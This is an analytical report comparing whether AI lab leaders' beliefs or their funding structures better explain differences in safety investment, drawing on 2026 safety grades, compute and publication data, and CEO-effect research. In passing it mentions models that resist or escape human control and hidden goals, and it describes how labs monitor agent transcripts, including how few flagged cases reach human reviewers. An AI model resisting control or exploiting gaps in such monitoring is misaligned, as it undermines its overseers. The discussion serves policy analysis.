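# Leaders' Beliefs and Funding Structure as Drivers of AI Labs' Investment in Safety

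## What do "leaders' beliefs" and "funding structure" mean for an AI lab?

A commercial AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds large general-purpose AI models, like those behind Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Labs also do safety work. They test models for dangerous abilities, study why models misbehave, build safeguards against misuse, and decide whether a model is fit to release. Some labs invest heavily in this work and others very little. One explanation is what their leaders believe about the danger. A rival explanation is their funding structure, meaning who provides the money and on what terms.

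The type of funder does not by itself determine how an AI lab treats safety. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab both sit inside corporations that pay for them out of advertising profits, and Anthropic and the French company Mistral both raised their capital from outside investors, yet the companies in each pair treat safety differently. In the summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded companies' safety practices on the US school scale (an F counts 0, an A counts 4.0). Anthropic came first and Mistral last of nine, while Google DeepMind placed just above Meta, which had climbed from sixth to fourth.

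The strongest argument for the influence of leaders' beliefs is that few customers pay for research on whether a future model might escape human control, so that part of the budget is discretionary. Whoever has the final say over staff and computing power sets it according to their own judgement of the danger. On this view, if two labs swapped leaders but kept their funding, their levels of safety investment would follow the leaders within a few years.

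If funding structure is the main driver, labs that swapped leaders would soon be run much as they were before. The argument is that building the most capable models costs so much that a lab survives only on terms its funders accept. Funders can choose a lab's leaders and refuse it further funding if it falls behind, so leaders can act on their convictions only as far as the funding allows.

Nobody can experimentally vary a lab's leaders or funding, so the evidence has to come from comparing labs and from watching single labs as their leaders or funding change. Both methods require definitions of "leaders' beliefs" and "funding structure" precise enough that claims about a lab can be shown to be false.

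### Safety investment

Safety investment means the staff, computing power, money and decision-making authority that a lab gives to making its AI systems safe. Its public statements about safety don't count.

Computing power belongs on the list because safety researchers need to run experiments on large models, and capacity is scarce. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI split its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). Safety experiments presumably run mostly on the R&D half, where they compete with work on the next model.

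Decision authority is the easiest part to overlook, because a lab could employ hundreds of safety researchers whose findings never delay a product. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found this authority weak even at the labs they ranked highest. They urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

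A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules linking dangerous abilities in its models to tests and safeguards. It may include a pause pledge, which is a promise to stop training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Frameworks and pledges count as safety investment only to the extent that they bind the lab. xAI, Elon Musk's lab, has a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision. They also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

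The Index is itself a proxy. Its graders worked from public material and a company survey, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026, so a secretive lab with an excellent safety team would probably score lower than it deserves. The panel also treats existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster) as one of six main domains, so a lab leader who thinks that danger is fanciful would object to the criteria as well as the grade.

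### What leaders believe

Leaders' beliefs are what the people who control a lab think about AI risk. The usual labels, "worried" and "sceptical", combine three opinions, and a leader can hold one without the others.

Leaders' beliefs include how likely they think serious harm from AI is and which harms they count as safety matters. A leader may care a great deal about fraud or harm to children and give little thought to a model that resists human control. Much of what labs report as safety progress has little to do with loss of control, the scenario in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI for its regular reports on disrupting malicious uses and Google DeepMind for its watermarks, which mark content as AI-made.

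The remaining opinion concerns whether the lab's own safety work would reduce the harm. Someone can think catastrophe is quite likely and still believe that more safety research at this one company would change almost nothing. Such doubts aren't limited to people who want to spend less. Reviewers for the Index questioned interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention". People can also doubt whether one lab's restraint would help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as willing to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

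The benefit a leader expects from safety spending is their estimate of the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of that risk they think the spending would remove. In an invented example, one leader puts the chance at 10% and thinks another billion dollars of safety work would remove a hundredth of it, so they expect the money to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Another leader puts the chance at 1% but thinks the same billion would remove a tenth of it, so they expect the same reduction. The first leader thinks catastrophe is ten times as likely but has no more reason to spend. If either leader thought the work was useless, they would expect no reduction, however likely they thought catastrophe was.

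Leaders' beliefs are hard to determine because what they say about risk (their stated beliefs) can differ from what their decisions imply they think (their revealed beliefs), especially decisions that require them to give something up. The Future of Life Institute reports such a gap at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, where leaders' reassuring public messages didn't match the companies' commercial conduct or their stance on legislation.

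Statements also vary with the audience. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the same filing closely, got nearly the opposite impression, that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Both readings seem fair. A company selling shares has legal reasons to list every risk and commercial reasons to sound like a normal business, so a prospectus is weak evidence of what its chief executive privately believes.

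Revealed beliefs look like the better measure, but using them can make the argument circular. If a small safety budget is the evidence that a leader is sceptical, then "sceptical leaders have small safety budgets" is true by definition and explains nothing. A fair test has to infer the belief from something else, such as what the leader said or did before running a lab, which laws the leader supports, or what money the leader has turned down.

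### Where the money comes from, and on what terms

Funding structure also divides into three parts: the source of the money, the slack it leaves, and the control rights that come with it.

A parent-funded lab belongs to a larger company that pays for it from other business. An independent lab raises its own capital from venture funds, corporate partners or public markets, and relies on that and its own revenue. The two categories overlap. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so Google pays for one leading lab outright and part-owns a rival. Amazon also invested $50 billion in OpenAI in early 2026, alongside $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). Nvidia and Microsoft also hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the two labs share major investors, the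 identity of their largest backers probably doesn't explain their differences on safety.

Slack is money or computing power beyond what a company needs to survive and compete, so a large company doesn't necessarily have much of it. A lab with a rich parent company gets slack only if the parent chooses to share its resources. Meta owns a very large number of AI chips, but its AI lab gets only some of them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the lab was using the equivalent of about 1.0 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 1.2 million at Anthropic, 1.6 million at Google DeepMind and 1.7 million at OpenAI. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and those for Meta and Anthropic overlap heavily.

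Cash can mislead in the same way. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October 2026, by Mowshowitz's account, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep another $117 billion from its share sale. But it also had roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. How much of the cash is slack depends on how fast revenue grows, which nobody knows.

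Control rights are the votes, board seats and contract terms that decide who can overrule or replace a company's leaders. Funding often comes with control rights, but a lab can separate the two. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic, for example, carry no vote on general matters. Suppliers do have contractual rights, such as over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

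Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a US company structure whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This structure lets directors spend on safety even when that reduces profit, but it doesn't specify how much they should spend or, probably more importantly, who picks them.

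### The main labs in December 2026

For the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, the arrangements at the start of December 2026 were these.

| Lab | Who pays for it | Who controls it | Stated view of AI risk (leader or company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stock market investors, corporate partners including Amazon and Google, its own revenue | A trust elects four of seven directors; a share held by the founders decides the other three | Company warns investors of possible existential risk |
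| OpenAI | Private investors including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank, its own revenue | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director | Company calls for global institutions that could slow development |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google, as its parent | Leaders make safety commitments and strike a reassuring tone |
| Meta's AI lab | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than half of Meta's votes | Company's safety framework provides for loss of control |
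| xAI, now SpaceXAI | SpaceX | Elon Musk, through SpaceX shares with extra votes | Musk warns publicly of the danger |

Some of these entries changed very recently. Anthropic, which had been planning a stock market listing, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, Oreskovic (2026) points out that it is the first listed company whose main business is frontier models (the most capable models), since Google and Meta can fall back on search and social media.

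OpenAI has had its present structure since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group, at any time. When the structure took effect, the Foundation owned 26% of the company's shares and Microsoft about 27%, and the company has sold a great deal of stock since. The Foundation has strong formal power, but nearly all of its directors at that time, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so it's hard to say how much of an outside check it provides. OpenAI is still private, and *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for its listing.

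xAI is the awkward case for any tidy sorting by source. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI in July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. In October Musk said that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. The older name, xAI, is still the clearest. On paper the lab went from independent to parent-funded in a single step. The parent, though, is nothing like Google. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, described it that month as losing more money than it made. And yet Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, Anthropic and Google among them, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to be what limits safety research at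 xAI.

The last column is the least reliable. Three of its entries record a company's official position, which lawyers and communications staff help write. Mistral would be easier to fill in, since the Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay the risks of frontier models and at times dismiss them. The Chinese companies in the Index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai) are harder, because the reviewers found that they mostly defer to government guidance, which is little evidence of what their leaders think.

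Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders worry about AI risk, rank above Meta, xAI and Mistral, but the leaders of the lower-ranked labs are not all sceptics. Musk takes AI risk seriously, yet the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. He may think the danger is real but the usual safety research is useless against it, or the explanation may lie in xAI's finances and its race to catch up. Classing xAI and Meta together as sceptical because both spend less on safety than the top labs would assume that leaders' beliefs determine spending. The label may not fit Meta very well either, given how far it has climbed in the rankings.

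## How much do the labs invest in safety, and which factor tracks the differences?

Outsiders can estimate a lab's safety investment from four measures: the share of its computing power used for safety work, the number of people doing that work, the share of its publications that concern safety, and the grades outside reviewers give it. Only the grades cover all the main labs on a common scale, so a test of whether leaders' beliefs or funding structure better tracks the differences has to use them, even though they are the least direct measure of a lab's safety budget.

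### Share of computing power

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate excludes the computing used to run Claude for customers. Anthropic published it on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

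The 6% figure covers only computing power, so it doesn't measure overall effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site. That seems right, since probing a finished model for hidden goals takes far fewer chips than training it did. A lab could therefore assign a fifth of its researchers to safety and still use only a single-digit share of its computing power on safety research. But the share could also be low because safety researchers are asking for chips and not getting them, and the percentage alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

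A percentage also doesn't show how much computing a lab devotes to safety in absolute terms. If roughly half of the 1.2 million chips that Epoch AI estimated for Anthropic went to R&D, as at OpenAI, 6% of that half would be some 36,000 chips. A lab a tenth of Anthropic's size would have to devote 60% of its R&D computing to safety to match that. The percentage also depends on which week is measured, because training runs come in bursts. The safety share would be lower in a week with a large run under way than in a quiet one, even if the lab's priorities hadn't changed.

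A lab's reported safety share also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better product. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition of capabilities work that regulators could use to cap it, and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy to sort all work perfectly. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities. A lab that counted them as safety could report a noticeably higher safety share for the same week's work.

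Anthropic made its disclosure days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company said it would expect its numbers to shift if the labs coordinated. If the safety share is one of those numbers, the same leaders would divide their chips differently in a coordinated slowdown, and the 6% reflects competition as well as their convictions.

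No other major lab appears to publish a comparable share. The nearest figure comes from OpenAI, which said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). That figure measures the computing used to monitor models at work, whereas Anthropic's is a share of R&D computing, so the two don't show that OpenAI invests three times as much. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to long-term safety research isn't comparable either, because it doesn't show how much the researchers received.

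In November 2026, Lifland proposed a system that would fill this gap, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how much computing goes to AI R&D, to safety R&D and to serving customers. Outside auditors would check that the chips they can see are used as reported and that the company has no others. Anthropic plans something partly similar, with evaluators from several outside organisations monitoring its figures from inside the company. But figures from one lab, however well audited, would not help explain why labs differ.

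### Headcount

The number of safety staff at a lab depends on who is counted. A narrow count includes only the people who study how to keep future models under human control. A broad one adds everyone who tests releases, blocks fraudsters or handles reports of abuse, and could easily be several times larger. Many engineers also split their time between safety and other work. The labs don't appear to publish headcounts using a common definition, so the evidence on staff is mostly about extreme cases, such as xAI, where the reviewers could not find a meaningful safety team.

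Headcount is also becoming less informative as AI takes over research tasks, because a safety team of 50 people who each direct a dozen capable agents isn't the same investment as a team of 50 without them. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. These figures are rough because they come from a sample of about 15,000 tasks, and Claude itself judged how automated each kind of task was.

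A headcount leaves out most of the investment in monitoring AI agents, which consists of chips and software. Anthropic's automatic systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human reviewer. Doubling the number that people read would add staff but barely change the total amount of checking.

### Share of publications

The labs' publications, at least, are public, and Finke used them in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* The study collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which begins in 2023. A Gemini model estimated from each title how likely the item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety estimates to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the chance that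 a new publication concerned safety changed over time.

The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell markedly at Anthropic. The decline at Anthropic surprised Finke, who concluded that the company's reputation for safety rests mostly on its output from around 2023. Finke also concluded that someone judging the recent publications afresh might rank Anthropic level with OpenAI.

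That is probably too harsh on Anthropic. A commenter pointed out that the company puts many of its alignment posts on a separate website that the analysis didn't cover. Finke also suggested a harmless explanation, that the people who build products like Claude Code had started publishing more. The three companies' 90% uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly overlap. Google DeepMind's share also isn't comparable with the other two, because it is based on papers in an index rather than blog posts on a company's front page. DeepMind's index includes much scientific work unrelated to Gemini, which lowers its safety share.

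A deeper problem is that labs publish most of their safety research and little of the work that makes frontier models more capable. Suppose a lab finishes 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects in a year, and publishes all the safety projects but only 20 of the others. Half of its publications concern safety, although safety is a tenth of its work. If another lab with the same projects publishes all its safety work and 60 of its capabilities projects, safety makes up 25% of its publications, so the more secretive lab looks twice as committed to safety.

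Finke described the study as an accurate measurement of something with a dubious connection to the thing of interest, which is a fair summary. If the trends were real, neither explanation would fit them well. Anthropic kept the same chief executive throughout and took in far more outside capital, so a falling safety share would suggest that funding matters. But OpenAI also took in far more outside capital, and its share rose.

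### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute publishes the only grades that cover all the main labs across so many kinds of safety practice. For the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers agreed.

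The Risk Assessment and Current Harms domains are especially useful here. Risk Assessment covers testing, including whether a company checks its models for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test them before release and pays people to find flaws. Reviewers were to judge the tests companies had carried out and ignore stated commitments. Current Harms covers how released models perform on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, safety incidents and military use.

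| Lab | Overall score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Source of money | Leader counted as a signatory of the 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Independent | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | Independent | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Parent | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Parent | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | Independent | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | Parent | No |
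| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | Parent | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | Parent | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Independent | No |

The largest gap between neighbouring labs is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. The differences below Meta are small, and Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful.

### Testing beliefs against the source of money

The test splits the nine labs into two groups, once by source of money and once by leaders' beliefs, and measures how much of the spread in scores each split accounts for. The average score is 1.27. The total spread, which is the sum of the nine labs' squared differences from that average, is 5.72.

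The next step is to replace each lab's score with its group's average and repeat the sum. The result will be zero if the two groups have the same average and close to 5.72 if they score very differently. Dividing the new total by 5.72 gives the share of the variance that the sorting accounts for.

Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud, xAI and DeepSeek count as parent-funded, DeepSeek because the hedge fund High-Flyer founded and funded it. They average 1.06, while the independent labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Mistral, average 1.54. This split accounts for 0.50 of the 5.72 total variation, or about 9%. Randomly dividing nine labs into two groups would account for 12.5% on average, so the source of money explains no more of the variation than chance would. The independent labs' slightly higher average also runs against the idea that a rich parent gives a lab room to be careful.

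Sorting labs by their leaders' beliefs requires evidence other than their safety budgets. One candidate is whether a leader signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did not. The leaders of the three Chinese companies also count as non-signatories in this test.

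The signatories' labs average 2.32 and the other six average 0.75. The two groups contribute 3.26 and 1.63 to the between-group sum of squares, which comes to 4.89, or about 85% of the total. The signatories run the three highest-scoring labs, so no other choice of three labs out of the nine would explain more of the variance. There are 84 ways to choose three labs, so this would be quite a coincidence if signing had nothing to do with the scores.

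The 85% depends heavily on Musk, though. Two months before the statement, he signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute itself, that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. If the test is stated belief in the danger, he belongs with the believers at least as clearly as the statement's signatories do. Moving him lowers the believers' average to 1.90, raises the others' to 0.77, and cuts the share of variance to about 49%, which seems a fairer headline figure.

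Google DeepMind is also hard to classify, because Google controls it and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, didn't sign the statement. If Pichai counts as the leader instead of Hassabis, and Musk counts as a non-believer, beliefs account for about 64% of the differences. If Musk counts as a believer as well, the figure falls to 27%. That is still above the 9% for source of money, but with only nine labs the gap is too small to be conclusive. The 9% also depends on how xAI is classified. It was an independent lab until February 2026, and if it still counts as one, the source of money accounts for only about 1%.

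The same calculations work for single domains if letter grades are converted to grade points (2.3 for a C+, 0.7 for a D-).

| Scores compared | Source of money | Signatories | Signatories plus Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, nine labs | 9% | 85% | 49% |
| Overall score, without the three Chinese labs | 6% | 83% | 36% |
| Risk Assessment only | 2% | 84% | 65% |
| Current Harms only | 10% | 56% | 15% |

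Risk Assessment is the most useful domain result because it focuses on tests that companies ran, which makes it a closer measure of investment than the overall score. The signatories' labs all got a C+, while four of the other six got an F. Beliefs still account for 84% of the variance in these grades. The share is 65% even with Musk among the believers, because xAI's D- is better than most non-signatories' grades. Letter grades are coarse, however. The Institute ranks OpenAI first in this domain but gives it the same published grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

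The pattern is much weaker for Current Harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better than Meta and xAI got an F. That domain depends more on how released models behave, and customers and regulators want chatbots not to produce harmful text regardless of what a chief executive thinks about extinction. The weaker pattern fits the idea that leaders' beliefs matter most for safety work that nobody outside the lab demands. With so few labs, it could also be noise.

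### Why this is weak evidence

Nine labs are too few to separate correlated explanations, and almost any sensible difference between the top and bottom of the table will seem to explain the scores. For example, the Future of Life Institute sent its survey to all nine companies, and the five that replied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) have the five highest scores. Sorting the labs by whether they replied accounts for about 61% of the variance in scores, more than sorting them by their leaders' beliefs does if Musk counts as a believer. Replying to a survey presumably doesn't cause a lab to invest in safety, but careful labs may be more willing to reply, or replying may itself raise a lab's score.

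Replying to the survey may earn companies credit, since participation is one of the 37 indicators. xAI failed to return the survey for the first time since the Index began, and its grade dropped from a D to an F. Some of that drop may reflect missing evidence rather than a smaller effort. The Institute also couldn't grade what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

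A more serious worry is that the grades partly measure leaders' beliefs, the factor that is supposed to explain them. One indicator is whether company leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic AI risks, and another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it's safe. A chief executive can therefore raise the company's score by talking about extinction, without hiring any safety researchers. The Risk Assessment grades avoid most of this problem, so the 84% is more persuasive than the 85%.

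The grades may depend on who did the grading. The Institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and it chose the indicators and the panel. One of the seven reviewers, David Krueger, initiated the statement that the test uses to identify believers. The reviewers are respected experts, and they were not generous to the signatories, whose best overall grade was a C+. But people who worry about extinction will naturally think that a lab that tests for that risk is better run, and a panel of, say, consumer protection lawyers might have ranked the labs differently.

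The belief measure also has faults. Signing a one-sentence statement required no sacrifice, so a signature shows only what a leader claimed to believe. All three signatories already ran labs with safety researchers, and having an established safety programme may have made them more inclined to sign. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek were all founded in 2023, some of them within weeks of the statement, so their leaders' names may be missing only because nobody asked them to sign.

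The signatories' labs are also older and have more chips than most of the others. The four highest scorers are the only four labs that Epoch AI estimates have the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips. A lab of that size can afford a large testing programme whatever its leader believes, so spare resources may account for some of what the test attributes to beliefs. Sorting labs into parent-funded and independent can't reveal this, because it puts Alibaba Cloud and Google DeepMind in the same group. The 9% is therefore evidence against only one version of the funding explanation, that safety investment depends on whether the money comes from a parent company or from outside investors.

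## How could a leader's beliefs set the safety budget?

Across nine labs, safety grades track leaders' stated beliefs more closely than they track funding sources, but this pattern doesn't explain how a belief leads to chips or staff for safety, or to a delayed release. A leader can influence safety investment by allocating resources, choosing people, defining what counts as safety, giving someone else the power to stop a release, and attracting staff and investors who already share their beliefs. Management researchers have tried for decades to measure how much chief executives in other industries shape their companies, and they still disagree.

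### From belief to budget

A leader's beliefs affect the safety budget most directly through the allocation of computing power. Team leaders can settle small conflicts over chips among themselves, but the chief executive usually decides the overall split.

Suppose a lab has 100 blocks of computing power for R&D, and its leader values each block of capabilities work at 1. Safety blocks lose value as the best experiments run out, so the first is worth 5, the second 5/2, the third 5/3 and so on. The leader will fund five safety blocks, because the fifth is worth 1 and the sixth is worth less. A leader who thinks catastrophe is twice as likely will value every safety block twice as highly and fund ten. But people who think AI is very dangerous often think it will be very valuable too. If the second leader also values capabilities work twice as highly, the safety budget falls back to five blocks.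 This may be one reason some leaders' spending on safety doesn't match their warnings.

In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos model managers who must choose where to direct limited attention. They show that in complex environments this choice magnifies small differences in expertise, sometimes into large differences in what companies do. A chief executive who once did safety research will probably read the safety team's proposals more closely than one who came up through sales, and see more reasons to approve them.

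Leaders also choose the people who make the smaller decisions. The head of research decides which projects get chips each week, and the managers below them do most of the hiring, so a single senior appointment can affect hundreds of later choices. Views can also spread among people who already work together. Hudson (2025), in *Selection or Socialization*, studied the politics of top management teams at 823 US firms over 21 years and concluded that colleagues' influence on one another was the dominant mechanism. The pattern held whatever the chief executive's politics, which counts against the idea that teams simply come to think like their boss.

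A leader's own definition of safety also matters because, as Westover and Sheffield found, what counts as safety is fuzzy. A lab that has promised a tenth of its computing power to safety could keep the promise by counting work it would do for its customers anyway, such as blocking fraudsters. A leader who thinks loss of control is science fiction could do this sincerely, because they would regard the fraud team as the safety team.

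A leader may find it hardest to let a safety team delay a release, because a delay can lose sales and let a competitor take the lead. Strong beliefs can also make a leader less willing to grant this power, since someone confident in their own judgement of the danger may see no need for a body that can overrule it. OpenAI's leaders kept the power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and outsiders can't tell whether they did so because they care less about the risk or because they trust themselves to handle it. But a veto written into a company's rules can outlast the leader who granted it, whereas a successor can quickly cut a discretionary budget.

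Leaders' public views also affect who wants to work for them. *Red, blue, and purple firms*, by Gupta, Briscoe and Hambrick, measured the politics of Fortune 500 companies by their employees' political donations and found that these politics predicted the companies' advances in social responsibility. The link appeared stronger at companies that rely heavily on skilled staff, as AI labs do. Companies rarely hire by politics explicitly, but employees choose companies that share their politics, according to *Research reveals that a donor's company is best predictor of political leanings* (2016), a summary from the researchers' university. A worried leader would likewise tend to attract worried researchers, who would then press for more safety work, so the budget would reflect the staff's beliefs as well as the leader's.

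If investors also choose labs whose leaders share their beliefs, a lab's funding is partly a result of those beliefs. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that its purpose is humanity's long-term benefit, which warned anyone interested only in profit. This sorting can't be very strong among the largest backers, though, because Nvidia and Microsoft own shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How much room leaders have

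The general claim behind these channels is upper-echelons theory, which Hambrick and Mason (1984) proposed in *Upper Echelons* to explain why organisations differ. The theory holds that executives see their situation through what *Upper Echelons Theory*, a later summary, calls "their own highly personalized lenses", made up of their experience, values and personality. Their companies' decisions therefore reflect who they are. Hambrick and Mason expected managers' backgrounds to predict only some of what companies do.

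Other scholars replied that industry pressures and organisational habit leave executives little room to act on their preferences. In 1987 Donald Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein proposed a compromise based on managerial discretion, or how much freedom an executive has in making strategic choices. Leaders' beliefs should matter a lot where discretion is wide and hardly at all where it is narrow.

Leaders of frontier AI labs have wide discretion over safety budgets because nobody can demonstrate how much safety research is enough. Directors and investors therefore can't easily prove that a chief executive's figure is wrong. Voting control and spare resources add to this discretion. A leader who needs every chip to keep up with competitors has few resources left for acting on convictions.

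### Leaders' values and company spending

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for staff, communities or the environment beyond its legal duties. Researchers have measured it across more companies than most other voluntary activities. As with much safety research, executives can cut it without breaking the law or stopping production.

Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, coded the political donations of 249 chief executives in the ten years before they took the job. Because the donations came first, the researchers didn't have to infer values from the spending they wanted to explain. Companies with liberal chief executives made greater advances in corporate social responsibility than companies with conservative ones, and the difference was larger where the chief executive had more power. Some later researchers found no such link.

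Their most useful finding for AI labs is that liberal chief executives emphasised CSR even when the company was performing poorly, while conservative ones cut back. In *Left, Right and CSR* (2013), an extract on the website Social Science Space, Chin and colleagues call the conservatives "fair weather supporters", who back CSR when they think they can spare the resources. If safety works similarly, a lab with a sincere leader and a lab with a lukewarm one could have identical safety budgets while money is plentiful and differ only when it runs short.

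In *Shaped by Their Daughters*, Cronqvist and Yu (2017) used the sex of chief executives' children as a source of differences in the executives' values that no board would have selected for. They studied 416 chief executives of S&P 500 companies. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter had corporate social responsibility (CSR) ratings about 9.1% higher than the median firm's, according to *WSJ* (2017), a news item from Cronqvist's university, the University of Miami. In *CEOs with daughters make kinder, gentler bosses?*, Yu's business school, CEIBS, put the extra spending at $59.5 million a year.

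Parents don't choose a child's sex, so among executives with the same number of children, having a daughter is close to random. About half of parents with one child have a daughter, compared with seven in eight parents with three, so a comparison that ignored family size would partly measure the effect of having a large family. The study is good evidence that a leader's personal values can change company spending, but much weaker evidence about how much of the difference between companies is due to their leaders.

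The measurable part of leaders' values seems to have a modest effect. Li, Tosun and Eshraghi built an index of S&P 500 chief executives' values and found that an increase of one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap between two executives, was associated with an environmental, social and governance score about 2% higher. *CEO Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility and Irresponsibility* (Ozgen, Sim and colleagues, 2026) pooled 420 studies and found that most of the traits studied were related to corporate social responsibility (CSR), but less consistently to irresponsible conduct. Companies that did more CSR also tended to behave more irresponsibly. A lab could similarly run a large safety programme and still release models recklessly, so leaders' beliefs may be more evident in research budgets than in how cautiously labs release models.

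### How large the effect of leaders is

Researchers can also estimate how much of the variation between companies is associated with who the chief executive is, whatever the reason for the link, without measuring particular values. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) did this for the corporate social responsibility (CSR) scores of US companies between 1992 and 2015. Its estimates ranged from about 7% to 30%, depending on the method.

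| Method | What each chief executive's record is compared with | Chief executives in sample | Share of variation credited to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "CEO in context" | The company's state before they arrived, and its industry that year | 1,199 | 29.8% |
| Multilevel model | Company and industry averages, estimated together | 1,935 | 22.3% |
| Expanded mover method | Their record at another company, and other chief executives at the same one | 159 | 15.3% |
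| Sequential analysis of variance | The company's average over the whole period | 1,935 | 12.7% |
| Mover method | Their record at another company | 48 | 6.8% |

Wernicke and colleagues explain much of the spread using the example of a company whose three successive chief executives scored 5, 10 and 12. Comparing the second executive with the company's average of 9 gives a difference of 1. The "CEO in context" method compares the second executive with the first, which gives a difference of 5.

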